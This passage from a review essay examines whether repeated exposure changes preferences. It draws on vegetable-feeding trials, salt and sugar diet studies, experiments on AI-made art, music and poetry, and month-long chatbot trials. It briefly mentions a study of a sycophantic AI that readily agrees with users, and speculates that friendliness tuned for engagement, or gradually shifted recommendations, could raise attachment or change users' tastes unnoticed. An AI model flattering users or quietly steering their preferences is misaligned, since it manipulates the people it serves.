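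These figures are averages, and children vary a great deal. *Learning to Eat Vegetables in Early Life* (Caton, Blundell and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 332 British, French and Danish children aged 4 to 38 months, each of whom received artichoke purée 5 to 10 times. About 40 percent ate steadily more over time. Another 21 percent ate more than three quarters of the purée every time, so their intake had little room to rise. But 16 percent were still eating less than 10 g by the fifth serving, and the rest followed no clear pattern. Refusal was more common among the older children, and a child who refuses to taste a serving gets no taste exposure from it.

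Appleton, Hemingway and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing vegetable intakes*, reviewed the wider literature and counted 23 attempts to raise vegetable intake or liking through repeated exposure. Sixteen, or 70 percent, had some success. However, many had an effect on one measure but not another, and the effects were often small and tended to apply only to the vegetable the children had tasted. Researchers may also have left failed trials unpublished.

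In a British trial with 221 pairs of three-year-old twins, children who tasted a disliked vegetable every day for two weeks, with stickers as a reward, increased their intake of it by about 4 g, or a mouthful, while untreated children increased theirs by 0.6 g. The difference was statistically significant but too small to change a child's diet much.

### How long the change lasts and how far it spreads

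The gain lasted in several trials. After ten servings of artichoke purée, Danish two- and three-year-olds ate 4.6 times as much as at the start, and they were still eating that much six months later. In a French trial with salsify, a root vegetable, the increase also lasted six months.

Other gains faded, though some lasted for months after the exposure ended. Infants aged 4 to 8 months who had learned to eat artichoke purée still ate more of it after three months, but not after six. In another trial, babies who were given certain vegetables mixed into milk and then baby rice ate more of them and liked them more, but the difference was gone six months later. Babies who began solid food with vegetables rather than fruit ate more vegetables at 12 months of age, by their parents' account, but not at 23 months. Many children start refusing foods at around two or three, including some they used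 to like, which may be one reason early gains disappear.

The evidence that liking spreads to other foods is weaker. Karagiannaki and colleagues also asked the children about broccoli and cauliflower, which belong to the same plant family as daikon, and about celeriac and beetroot. They found no systematic change. The children did accept sliced daikon after eating it grated. Nekitsing and colleagues write that exposure to a single vegetable has durable effects, but that there is no evidence these extend beyond that vegetable.

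Babies seem to generalise a little more. *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food* (Mura Paroche, Caton and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 39 infants ate one brand of a fruit or vegetable for ten days. Afterwards they ate more of similar foods, but not of different ones. Another study followed children whose parents regularly gave them sugar water. At two, these children drank more sugar water than others, but no more of a sweetened fruit drink. They had apparently learned that water should be sweet, without acquiring a stronger taste for sweetness in general.

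If music worked like this, coming to like one trance track would not make a listener like trance in general. But most vegetable trials repeat a single food, whereas the students who learned to like a pattern of letters had seen 16 different examples of it. Appleton and colleagues report early evidence that exposure to many vegetables leads children to eat more kinds of vegetables, and Nekitsing and colleagues also mention some generalisation after tasting several. Recommender systems usually supply many examples of a style rather than repeating one song, so trials with a single vegetable may underestimate how far these systems' influence spreads.

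### Four ways of learning to like a food

Learned safety, the simplest mechanism, applies Zajonc's idea of fading wariness to food. A child who feels fine after eating something new is less wary of it next time. Mura Paroche and colleagues describe a test in which 43 young children either looked at or tasted unfamiliar fruits 5, 10 or 15 times. Looking at the fruits made the children prefer their appearance, but only tasting them made the children prefer their taste. Learned safety predicts this result, because looking at a fruit can't show a child that it is safe to eat.

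Seeing a food may still lead people to try it. In one study, toddlers who spent two weeks with a picture book about an unfamiliar vegetable later ate more of it than of a vegetable they had not seen. The difference between seeing a food and tasting it matters for AI systems because a music service plays the song itself, while a chatbot that recommends a restaurant only describes the food.

People can also come to like a food because they have eaten it with a flavour they already enjoy. Appleton and colleagues counted 14 attempts to use this method, of which 12 had some success. But a child who eats a vegetable with apple sauce is also getting used to the vegetable, and when researchers compared this method with repeated exposure alone, the added flavour usually made no further difference. In the salsify trial, plain purée increased intake more than purée with salt or nutmeg did.

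Pairing a flavour with nutrients relies on the body's response to energy, so people should come to like a flavour that reliably precedes a satisfying meal. Caton and colleagues tested this by adding sunflower oil to some of the artichoke purée, which tripled its energy content. Intake rose least among the children who got the oil, perhaps because the richer purée filled them up. In a Dutch trial with vegetable soup, children preferred the flavour they had eaten in a high-energy version, but the preference was gone two months later. Nutrients therefore seem to contribute little in these trials, although the children were mostly well fed, and hunger might change the result.

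The last mechanism is social modelling, or learning by watching others. Holley, Farrow and Haycraft (2017), in *A Systematic Review of Methods for Increasing Vegetable Consumption in Early Childhood*, consider other children particularly effective models. In one trial, 3- to 5-year-olds watched a video of another child eating a vegetable. A week later they ate 15.5 g of it on average, compared with 5.9 g among children who had watched something else or nothing. The groups had not differed on the day of the video or the day after, which is odd, and with only 42 children the result could be due to chance. A nursery programme that combined modelling with small rewards had a larger effect. Its 20 children went from eating 29 percent of a portion to 86 percent, and still ate that much six months later. But the programme had no separate control group, and its design can't separate the effect of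 the models from that of the rewards.

These mechanisms usually operate together at family meals. They limit what a feeding trial can prove about mere exposure, because a parent who praises a child for each bite is adding a reward to the exposure.

### Chilli, coffee and Brussels sprouts

People are roughly neutral about daikon at first, but they find chilli painful, yet a large part of humanity chooses to eat it every day. The psychologist Paul Rozin studied how people come to like chilli, most notably in 1980, when he and Deborah Schiller compared American students with people in a village in the Mexican highlands. Village children ate chilli in gradually increasing amounts, saw older people enjoying it, and came to like it during childhood.

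Rozin and Schiller found that chilli eaters lose a little sensitivity to the burn, but far too little to explain why they like it. People who like chilli still feel the burn and enjoy it, and many prefer it just short of unbearable. Rozin later called this "benign masochism", meaning that people enjoy an alarm from the body because they know they are in no danger. He compared it with the pleasure of roller coasters and sad films.

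Rozin also looked at the village's dogs and pigs, which had eaten chilli-flavoured leftovers for years without coming to prefer the hot food. If exposure, safety and nutrients were enough to create the preference, the animals should have developed it. The preference seems to require something that people have and these animals lack, such as the example of others or the ability to enjoy a threat known to be harmless.

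A person's taste for coffee is poor evidence of what repetition does by itself, because coffee's bitterness comes with caffeine. In experiments, the psychologist Martin Yeomans and colleagues found that regular caffeine users who had gone without caffeine came to prefer the flavour of a new drink that contained it. They had come to associate the flavour with relief from withdrawal. Many people also start drinking coffee with milk and sugar, which pairs the bitterness with flavours they already like.

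Repetition alone may not overcome a strong aversion. Holley and colleagues describe an experiment in which 29 children aged 3 to 5 tasted cauliflower and Brussels sprouts seven times, either plain or with cream cheese. Plain tastings were enough to increase the children's liking for cauliflower, but not for the more bitter sprouts. Children who had eaten their sprouts with cream cheese liked them more, even when the sprouts were later served plain.

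This failure deserves some weight because the study directly compared a mild food with a bitter one under the same procedure. But the study was small and stopped short of the usual 8 to 10 exposures. The researchers also waited until the end to measure how many children liked or ate the sprouts, so they could have missed a small improvement. The experiment suggests that strong bitterness is an obstacle, but it doesn't rule out that more tastings could overcome it.

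Chilli and coffee show that people can come to love something they first found unpleasant. But the people who came to love them kept eating or drinking them through the unpleasant stage, often because of other people, sugar or caffeine. A feed that users can leave at any moment usually gives them no such reason to continue.

### Less salt

Salt is the best evidence that exposure can change an adult's taste. *The Influence of Taste Liking* describes studies in which adults on a low-sodium diet came to prefer less salty food. They cut their sodium by 24 percent in a five-month study and by 21 percent in a year-long one. When people eat more salt, they come to prefer more of it.

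*Strategies for Reducing Salt and Sugar Intakes* reports that people's preferred saltiness first shifts after only 8 days of eating less salty food, and that a lasting shift occurs 4 to 12 weeks after they start a low-sodium diet. Producers have used this to lower the salt in bread gradually without losing customers' approval. An AI system that gradually changed what it supplies could likewise shift its users' preferences without their noticing, though the bread example does not prove this.

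The shift seems to come from tasting less salt rather than from consuming less sodium, according to *Reducing Sodium in Foods*. The same review mentions studies that found no such link, and *Effect of Salt Reduction on Consumer Acceptance and Sensory Quality of Food* describes conflicting results on how easily people adapt. *Validation of preferred salt concentration in soup* found no significant differences between regions of Japan in how palatable people considered soup, although people there generally assume that tastes in salt follow regional diets. That study had few participants in each region and did not record their eating habits in detail, so it is weak evidence against the diet trials.

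### But not less sweetness

If sweetness worked like salt, people on a less sweet diet would come to prefer less sweet food. Public health agencies, including the World Health Organization, have given advice based on this assumption. *The Sweet Tooth Trial* (Čad, Mars and colleagues, late 2025) tested it on 180 Dutch adults for six months.

The researchers supplied about half of each person's food. Sweet items made up 7 percent of the supplied foods and drinks in the low group, 35 percent in the regular group and 80 percent in the high group. The sweetness came from sugar, fruit, dairy or artificial sweeteners. At intervals the participants tasted lemonades, custards and cakes, each at five levels of sweetness, and rated how much they liked them. Half the test foods had familiar flavours such as strawberry. The others had unusual ones such as elderflower and tamarind, in case people's preferences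 were less fixed for flavours they weren't used to.

Liking for sweetness did not change in any group, in familiar or unfamiliar foods. No difference emerged between the groups in how much sweet food they chose from a breakfast buffet. After the six months, participants in the low and high groups went back to eating about as much sweet food as before, although all the foods they had eaten during the trial were still in the shops.

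The main weakness is that the diets differed less than planned. The high group was supposed to get 40 to 45 percent of its energy from sweet foods but reached 27 percent, compared with 21 percent in the regular group and 14 percent in the low group. A larger contrast might have produced an effect. But the low group had cut its share from about 20 percent to 14, a proportional drop of roughly 30 percent, which is at least as large as the sodium cuts that changed people's taste for salt. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things, but it makes too small a change in diet a less convincing explanation for the low group's result than for the high group's.

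Industry funding is another reason for caution. The funders included the American Beverage Association, the International Sweeteners Association, Cargill and Unilever. In the blog post *Industry-funded study of the week*, the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2026) points out that these funders would rather people did not worry about sweet foods. She accepts the finding but objects to using it against advice to eat less sugar, since there are other reasons to eat less of it. As precautions, the researchers published their plan in advance and an independent committee of scientists supervised them. Only 9 percent of participants guessed the purpose of the study.

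Earlier trials mostly agree with the result. *Study protocol of the sweet tooth study* (Čad, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which people spent three months on a low-sugar diet. The same pudding or drink tasted sweeter to them than before, but the level of sweetness they liked best did not change. Čad and colleagues know of only two long trials in which it did, and in both it changed only for sweet drinks much like those the participants had been consuming.

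Some evidence points in the opposite direction. After a day of mostly sweet food, people tend to want savoury snacks. *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* (Čad, Appleton and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a one-year weight-loss trial, people who avoided artificial sweeteners came to like sweet foods more, while those who consumed them did not. Several of the review's authors also ran the Sweet Tooth trial, and one works for Cargill, so the review is not independent confirmation. It also leaves open what happens in children. Prinz (2023), in *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight*, calls the evidence on children inconsistent, though Prinz works for the German Sugar Association.

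### Why salt and sweetness might differ

One possible explanation is that people judge saltiness relative to what they are used to. After weeks of low-salt food, ordinary soup tastes too salty, so they prefer less salt. This can't be the full explanation, because the low-sugar diet also made food taste sweeter without lowering the sweetness people preferred.

Biology may account for some of the difference. Newborns smile at sugar, but a liking for salt appears only at around six months, and *Reducing Sodium in Foods* treats that liking as largely learned. A new diet may change a preference learned from an earlier diet more easily than an innate one. However, innate responses can also change, as when adults come to enjoy bitter coffee.

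The trials also differed in what they changed. A low-sodium diet changes how salty familiar foods taste. In the Sweet Tooth trial, people ate more or fewer sweet foods, but the foods came from ordinary supermarkets and tasted as sweet as usual. A participant in the low group ate less cake without learning to expect cake to be less sweet. The finding that children had learned to like sweet water but not sweeter fruit drinks suggests that such expectations are specific to particular foods. As counterevidence, Čad and colleagues cite a six-month trial of less sweet soft drinks in which the preferred sweetness did not change either.

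None of these explanations is fully satisfactory. The most helpful trial would lower the salt in some people's everyday foods and the sugar in others' by the same proportion, but nobody seems to have run it. Innate liking fits the results best, but it is still a guess.

### Which tastes move

Repeated tasting can increase liking most when a person starts out disliking a food, provided the dislike is mild enough for them to keep tasting it. In an American school programme, 360 children of about ten tasted four vegetables weekly for ten weeks. Those who initially disliked carrots, tomatoes or peas came to like them more, while the liking of those who already liked them did not change. Seven-month-old babies also increased their intake of a disliked vegetable more than their intake of a liked one.

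Tastes for particular things also change more easily than general appetites. People learned to eat daikon and to expect less salt in their bread, but six months on different diets did not change people's general liking for sweetness. Saltiness is partly an exception, since it runs through the whole diet. People's preferred level of salt may have changed because they had learned it in the first place.

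Finally, a new taste lasts only if a person's surroundings sustain it. A preference for less salty food lasts while people stay on a low-salt diet, but they can lose it if they start eating more salt again. A music service has no final session, so it can sustain a new taste indefinitely.

By analogy, such a service should be able to give people a liking for an unfamiliar artist or genre more easily than it can change a broad appetite, such as how much novelty they want. It is hard to tell in advance which of these a given preference resembles. Before the trials, it would have been reasonable to expect salt and sugar to behave alike.

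## Experiments with AI-made pictures, music and writing

Contact with AI-made work could change how much people like a particular item, a recognisable AI style, or AI-made work in general. These attitudes can change separately. Someone might grow fond of one AI-made picture in a friend's kitchen, tire of the glossy look of AI pictures, and still object to AI art on principle. The style matters most for the claim that AI systems reshape tastes, because an image or music generator can produce something new every time. Most experiments so far concern AI-made work in general. Researchers show people a picture or play them a track once, and vary what they say about who made it.

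### Repeating the same AI-made pictures

The only direct tests of repetition appear to be two experiments in Smith's (2025) Duke University dissertation, *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*. Smith made 42 surrealist landscapes with DALL·E 2, an image generator OpenAI released in 2022. Participants saw some of the pictures three times each, for three seconds at a time. Smith then told them, falsely, that digital artists had made some of the pictures and AI the others. Finally, participants rated the repeated pictures and new ones on two five-point scales, one for how much they liked the picture and one for whether they thought a human or AI had made it.

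In the first experiment, with 88 people, repetition did not change liking, but participants judged repeated pictures slightly more likely to be human work. Smith had expected an effect like this because people also tend to believe statements more when they have heard them before. The effect disappeared when Smith repeated the experiment with 303 people. Repeated pictures averaged 2.93 on the scale of human authorship, and new ones averaged 2.90. For liking, the averages were 3.13 and 3.11.

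The larger experiment ruled out all but a tiny gain in liking. Smith's estimate was 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from about zero to 0.07. Three exposures are few, because liking typically peaks after 10 to 20. But on Zajonc's logarithmic curve, three exposures should produce roughly two fifths of the gain from 25. That would be about 0.3 points on Smith's scale, and the actual difference was 0.02.

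A better explanation may be that the procedure doesn't produce mere exposure effects very well. Smith used similar online procedures with abstract paintings, and liking for those did not rise either. Smith also tried Chinese characters, which resemble the invented ones Zajonc had used successfully. Students who could not read them rated the beauty of characters they had seen five times at 3.44 on average and new ones at 3.38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 36 students, that test could have missed a modest effect. But since the method has not clearly raised liking for anything, its results don't show that repetition works less well for AI art than for other art.

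One of the experiments with abstract paintings, which were not AI-made, did find an effect of repetition, but it was negative. Smith asked 84 people how much each painting moved them, and paintings they had already seen three times scored 2.96, against 3.19 for new ones. A separate group of 82 rated how much they liked the same paintings, and repetition made no difference. Repeated viewing may therefore make art less moving without making people like it less. Smith did not ask how much the AI-made landscapes moved people, so the same could be happening with AI art, and a company that tracked only likes would miss it.

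### What people lose when they read the label

People tend to rate the same work lower when they believe AI made it. Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, randomly divided 470 Americans into three groups. One group saw a picture with an introduction that correctly attributed it to AI, another saw the same picture attributed to an invented human artist, and the third saw no picture. On a seven-point scale of appreciation, which covered beauty and meaning, the picture averaged 4.32 with the AI label and 4.93 with the artist's name, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation.

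Such penalties vary with what researchers ask about. In the meta-analysis *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, de Rooij (2025) found a moderate penalty for judgments about knowledge and meaning (26 studies). The penalties were small for emotion and value, which includes liking (27 studies), and for basic perception (six studies). An AI label therefore seems to lower people's opinion of what a picture means more than their enjoyment of looking at it.

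The results also varied so much between studies that de Rooij doubts the bias is a fixed feature of how people respond to art. According to *Bias against AI art is so deep* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the meta-analysis, the penalty was weaker among younger people, and weaker in laboratories and galleries than online. In the report, de Rooij suggests that resistance to AI art may pass, as resistance to photography did. He also warns that many experiments presented AI as an independent artist, which may have provoked more hostility than artists' actual use of it would.

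The age difference is weak evidence for an effect of exposure. Younger people have probably seen more AI pictures, but they also differ from older people in many other ways, and a comparison of age groups doesn't show that anyone's view has changed. The penalty can also shrink without repetition. In *Where does the bias begin?*, an experiment from June 2026, viewers liked pictures labeled as AI-made 0.40 points less than pictures labeled as human-made. The gap was only about 0.12 when viewers also got a cue to the picture's meaning. If the public's dislike of AI art fades over the coming years, better captions could be part of the reason.

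The evidence on music is less clear. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) played AI-made excerpts to 178 people, who rated their liking from 1 to 5. Listeners who believed the excerpts came from film soundtracks gave them an average of 3.18, while those who knew AI had made them gave 2.88. A third group was told that the music was a mixture of human and AI work and had to guess which was which. This group gave an average of 2.87, so ratings were as low when listeners thought AI might have made the music as when they knew it had.

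Something other than a penalty for AI may explain this difference. Describing the music as a film soundtrack could have raised the first group's ratings, since it implies that a director chose the music to go with a story. Every group was told something about where the music came from, so there is no neutral rating for comparison. Having to guess the composer may also have made listening less enjoyable.

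Stammer and colleagues attribute most of the difference to general attitudes towards AI. Listeners with more favourable attitudes liked the music more, whichever group they were in. When the researchers adjusted for attitudes and personality, the gap between the soundtrack and AI groups fell from 0.30 to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant. But they had assigned people to groups at random, so pre-existing attitudes should have been similar across groups. They also measured attitudes after the music, when the label could already have influenced the answers. The adjusted estimate ranges from −0.02 to 0.43, which is compatible with no penalty and with a fairly large one.

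The label's effect, whatever its exact size, was smaller than the effect of the music's quality. Tracks from the music generator Suno scored 0.59 points higher than tracks from a competing system, Stable Audio.

### Preferences when nobody names the maker

People often prefer AI-made work when it isn't labelled. Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, showed 127 people 50 pairs of pictures and asked which picture in each pair they liked more. One was a lesser-known work by a famous painter, and the other was a DALL·E 2 imitation of that painter's style. The participants did not know that any of the pictures came from AI, and chose the AI picture more often than chance. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* (2024) also reports higher liking for AI images than for human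 ones, although its participants could not reliably tell the two apart.

These results depend on what the researchers chose to compare. Van Hees and colleagues avoided the painters' best-known works and selected the AI pictures by hand. Their experiment shows that people can prefer some AI pictures to some paintings by Monet or Cézanne, but not that they prefer AI art in general.

*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed Porter and Machery's poetry experiment. Participants read five poems by human poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and T. S. Eliot, and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in the style of other poets. The 230 participants who were told nothing about authorship rated the quality of the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 on average, and that of the human poems 4.18. Other participants were told either that named poets had written all the poems or that an AI program had.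 Naming poets as the authors raised ratings by 0.81 points, less than the 1.12-point lead the AI poems had among participants who were told nothing.

All of these are first impressions, and repetition may change them. Chaucer and Eliot are hard to enjoy on a single quick reading. On Berlyne's account, liking for complex things peaks later, so the human poems might catch up by the tenth reading. The AI poems could lose some of their appeal, as Thomas Kinkade's landscapes did when students saw them repeatedly, or they could gain appeal along with the human poems. Porter and Machery's participants read each poem only once, so their ratings don't show which of these would happen.

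### Why people can dislike AI art and love an AI picture

Many people who say they dislike AI art still choose it when they don't know AI made it. Chen and colleagues explain much of this with data from an online test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in 2024. Readers looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and guessed which ones a human had made. They also named a favourite and gave their opinion of AI art.

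Among the 9,152 people who named a favourite picture and judged whether a human or AI had made it, 77 percent thought a human had. Of the other readers, 55 percent thought so about the same pictures. The gap was 22 percentage points after Chen and colleagues adjusted for how human each picture looked to readers in general and how readily each person answered "human". The gap was almost the same for AI-made and human-made favourites, so it can't come only from people recognising famous paintings.

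Of the readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-made work as their favourite, and 80 percent of those believed a human had made it. Of the readers with the highest opinion of AI art, 60 percent did, and 56 percent of those believed a human had made it.

People may enjoy a picture more because they already believe a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as evidence that a person made it. The first explanation would account for why the link was strongest among readers who disliked AI art (25 percentage points) and weakest among those who liked it most (17 points). The second fits the poetry experiment, in which people rated each poem before saying who wrote it. Each additional rating point went with an 11.5-point rise in the chance that they would credit a human. But readers could have formed a suspicion about the author while still reading, so the order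 of the questions doesn't settle whether the enjoyment or the belief came first. Chen and colleagues conclude that both processes may operate, and that a desire to give consistent answers could also contribute.

People often give humans the credit for AI-made things they enjoy. In a possible example from Malecki and colleagues, participants who saw an AI-made picture under the name Mika J. Baker had a better opinion of careers in the arts than participants who saw no picture (5.89 against 5.47 on a seven-point scale). The researchers had not predicted this difference, so it needs confirmation.

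If this pattern is common, unlabelled AI work could change people's tastes without improving their opinion of AI. People would then still say in surveys that they dislike AI art, even as their clicks and saved pictures showed a growing taste for it.

### Whether AI work has a style of its own

People can acquire a taste for an AI style only if AI-made works have something perceptible in common. Van Hees and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. They asked a separate group of 137 people to pick out the AI-made picture in each of their 50 pairs, and this group did somewhat better than chance. The AI pictures that the first group preferred more strongly also tended to be easier for the second group to detect (a correlation of 0.42). Differences in brightness and contrast did not explain this, so some other visible quality apparently made pictures both more attractive and more recognisable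 as AI-made.

In music, by contrast, the excerpts that sounded more human also tended to be better liked, with a correlation of 0.78 among Stammer and colleagues' listeners who had to guess the composer. The signs of AI may be attractive polish in pictures but audible flaws in music. The tasks also differed, since these listeners were thinking about AI and the people who chose their favourite pictures were not. Neither experiment measured whether repeated contact with an AI style changes how much people like it.

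A style that keeps changing would also be hard to acquire a taste for. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025) describes a common assumption that AI pictures are abstract, with artificial colours and rigid shapes. It suggests that people may have learned this from early AI images, and that plenty of exposure to newer ones could correct it. Smith's and van Hees and colleagues' experiments used pictures from an image model that is now several generations old, so a liking for their look might not carry over to the AI pictures people see today.

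Some AI music starts out less familiar than human music, so repeated exposure could still make people like it more. In *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media* (2025), people watched videos with different soundtracks and found the AI-made music less familiar and more arousing than the human music. Their pupils also widened more, which the study interprets as a sign that AI music may take more effort to process. According to the fluency account of mere exposure, repetition increases liking most for music that is hard to process at first, but participants did not hear the AI music often enough to test this.

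### Whether contact changes opinions of AI art

Malecki and colleagues also tested whether seeing an AI-made picture changes what people think of AI. They asked whether AI deserves to count as an artist, whether it can plan or feel, and whether it threatens people's jobs and identity. The group that knew it had seen AI art did not differ significantly from the others on any of these questions. Its acceptance of AI as an artist averaged 2.66 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 among people who had seen no picture. That gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The study was large enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 0.3 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a small improvement. Malecki and colleagues think changing these views may take repeated exposure, more time or both.

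How much people enjoy AI art may matter more than how much of it they see. Among people who knew AI had made the picture, those who appreciated it more were also more willing to accept AI as an artist (a correlation of 0.49). Among those who thought Mika J. Baker had made it, the correlation was close to zero. Liking the picture may have made some people more accepting of AI as an artist, or people who already accepted AI art may have judged the picture more kindly.

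Contact with work attributed to AI could also worsen people's opinions of AI. Malecki and colleagues cite experiments by Gabbiadini and colleagues in which people who read a non-fiction text attributed to ChatGPT came to see the chatbot as more of a threat to jobs, safety and human uniqueness. Music and art attributed to AI also made people see AI as more of a threat to human identity.

In the Astral Codex Ten data, readers who regularly made or critiqued AI images were less inclined than occasional viewers to credit their favourites to humans (an 18-point difference from other readers' judgments, against 23). Among the 63 who called AI art their job or greatest passion, the difference was only 7 points, though this figure is imprecise because the group is so small. Over years of contact, they may have learned that they can love a picture without a human behind it. But people already comfortable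 with that idea are also more likely to take up AI art.

### Experiments that could separate item, style and category

According to *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review from August 2026, there is too little evidence to tell whether listeners develop preferences for AI music through familiarity. The review recommends studying repeated listening over longer periods instead of single exposures and short excerpts. AI-made pictures and poems need the same kind of research.

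An experiment on single items could keep most of Smith's design. Researchers would mix AI-made and human-made pictures, show each one 10 to 20 times over several days, and not mention AI until people had rated them. They could also include invented characters to check whether the procedure can produce a mere exposure effect at all.

To test whether exposure creates a taste for a style, researchers would have to measure how much people like new examples of it. One group could receive several pictures a day in the same AI style for a month, while another received human-made pictures of the same subjects. Both groups would then rate unfamiliar pictures in that style, pictures from a different generator, and unrelated pictures, such as photographs of furniture. If the first group had also come to like the furniture more, repetition might have made them rate everything more generously rather than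 given them a taste for the style. Testing everyone again a month later, with no more pictures in between, would show whether the change lasted. The same design would work with songs or poems.

The best measure of attitudes to AI art as a category is the label penalty, the drop in ratings when a picture is labelled as AI-made. One group could spend a month with labelled AI-made pictures, a second with the same pictures unlabelled, and a third with human-made pictures. Everyone would then rate new pictures with randomly assigned labels. If the penalty shrank only in the first group, that would suggest people need to know that AI made the things they enjoy before they think better of AI art.

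Such an experiment would need many participants if each person rated only one picture. If exposure halved the penalty Malecki and colleagues found, an experiment comparing exposed with unexposed people would need about 2,300 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, nearly five times as many as their study had. Asking each person to rate dozens of pictures, some under each label, would greatly reduce that number.

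## Randomised trials of repeated conversation with chatbots

Researchers have tested repetition far more thoroughly with chatbots than with AI-made pictures or music. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had UK adults talk to more or less friendly versions of one model for four weeks. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human listeners and tracked people's preferences over a month of daily AI conversations. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested three weeks with an AI that readily agrees with its user. Akbulut and colleagues, in their five-day personalisation study, also tracked how opinions of the chatbot changed from day to day.

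| Trial | Participants | Contact | Model | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 20 conversations in four weeks | Llama-3.1-70B | Friendliness, topic, memory |
| Shi and colleagues, short experiments | 944 | One five-minute conversation | GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6 | AI or human partner |
| Shi and colleagues, long trial | 981 | Daily for 28 days | GPT-4o | Topic, text or voice |
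| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 12 conversations in three weeks | GPT-4o | How far the AI agreed, or no AI |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Five daily conversations | Not named | Access to personal information |

Nearly all the results are self-reported, so they are better evidence of what people say about their preferences than of what people do. The named models are also older than today's best ones.

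Repeated conversation could also change preferences in ways other than mere exposure and habituation. People may learn how good the chatbot is, in which case their opinion of it should rise or fall quickly at first and then settle. The chatbot can also become the standard by which people judge other things, so that they rate a talk with a friend differently even if the friend hasn't changed.

### Friendliness loses most of its lead

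Kirk and colleagues made their five versions with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. They trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of contrasting replies, one warm and one detached. Adding the vector made the model joke, express emotions, claim life experience and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and impersonal. A multiplier, λ, set the strength at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. In simulated conversations, the vector kept working even when the user asked the model to change its manner, whereas written instructions often stopped working.

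Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, either about emotional and personal matters or about British politics. They rated each conversation from 0 to 100 after it ended. In the first session, the friendlier models (positive λ) scored 11 points higher on engagingness than the cooler ones (negative λ). By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

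Only about half of this change came from people tiring of friendliness. Ratings of the friendlier models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cooler ones rose by 0.19.

The fall in the friendlier models' appeal looks like habituation, although nobody tested whether it recovered after a few weeks' rest. The rise in the cooler models' appeal is a better candidate for mere exposure, since people came to like something that had appealed to them less at first. Ratings of helpfulness stayed level all month and hardly differed between friendlier and cooler models, which counts against the alternative explanation that people learned a dry chatbot can be useful.

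Both trends could have arisen because participants changed what they compared their model with. On the first day, they could compare it only with chatbots they already knew. By the twentieth, they may have been comparing it mainly with how it had performed the day before, which would move ratings of every version towards the middle. Switching some participants to a different version for the final session would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

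Whatever the cause, people's first ratings overstated how much they would enjoy friendliness later. This matters for RLHF because developers usually collect ratings of single interactions. Averaged over the month, the friendlier models' lead was 7.4 points, about two thirds of their lead in the first session. Emotional conversations also began 2.6 points ahead of political ones on engagingness, but over the whole month they had no clear advantage, and people found them less helpful.

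First ratings can also mislead because fluent, coherent writing impresses people immediately, while they find out only later whether the advice was useful. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reports that people revise their judgment of an AI's guidance after acting on it. They have learned about its quality, and a break from the chatbot wouldn't undo that.

Appeal doesn't always fade, however. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used a companion agent called PAIR for two weeks, and their average rating of its helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. They used it about as often as before but wrote less each time, perhaps because they had learned that short messages were enough. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a six-week trial of chatbots that coached people to exercise. Empathy had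 no consistent effect on people's opinions, but those opinions improved modestly with repeated use. Eighteen participants dropped out, and people who stay with a chatbot probably like it more than those who leave.

Together, these studies suggest that people tire of a chatbot's charm sooner than of its usefulness. This conclusion is tentative because the evidence on usefulness comes from smaller studies of quite different systems.

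### The most appealing dose of friendliness

Pharmacologists draw dose-response curves to show how the effect of a drug changes with the amount a patient takes. Kirk and colleagues did the same for friendliness. The curve that fitted engagingness best has the form

*f*(λ) = *aλ* − *bλ*² − *cλ*³,

where *a*, *b* and *c* are positive and *f* is the change in rating compared with the unsteered model. When λ is small, the first term dominates, so a little more friendliness raises the rating. As λ approaches 1, the other two terms catch up and pull the rating down. With the invented values *a* = 8, *b* = 4 and *c* = 4, the coldest model would score 8 points below the unsteered one. The rating would peak about 2.5 points above it, near λ = 0.55, and the friendliest model would be back level with it.

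This curve resembles the inverted U that Montoya and colleagues found for repeated pictures. But it compares different people, each given only one dose, so it doesn't show how one person's boredom changes over time.

Of the five doses, λ = 0.5 produced the highest engagement. Since the neighbouring doses were 0 and 1, the true peak could be somewhat lower or higher. Kirk and colleagues compare the aversion to very friendly models with the uncanny valley, the discomfort people can feel at robots that look almost human. For example, a model's claim to have had a childhood may seem false to users. Incoherence is a less likely reason for the aversion, because steering hardly affected how coherent the model seemed in a preliminary study with 297 people.

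The same dose also produced the most attachment, the greatest tendency to see the AI as a friend and the strongest desire for future AI companionship. A company that tuned a chatbot's friendliness only for engagement could therefore also maximise attachment. Commercial models may already be close to that level of friendliness. Kirk and colleagues had another model score 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model was about as friendly as theirs at λ = 0.28. Friendliness had been rising by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

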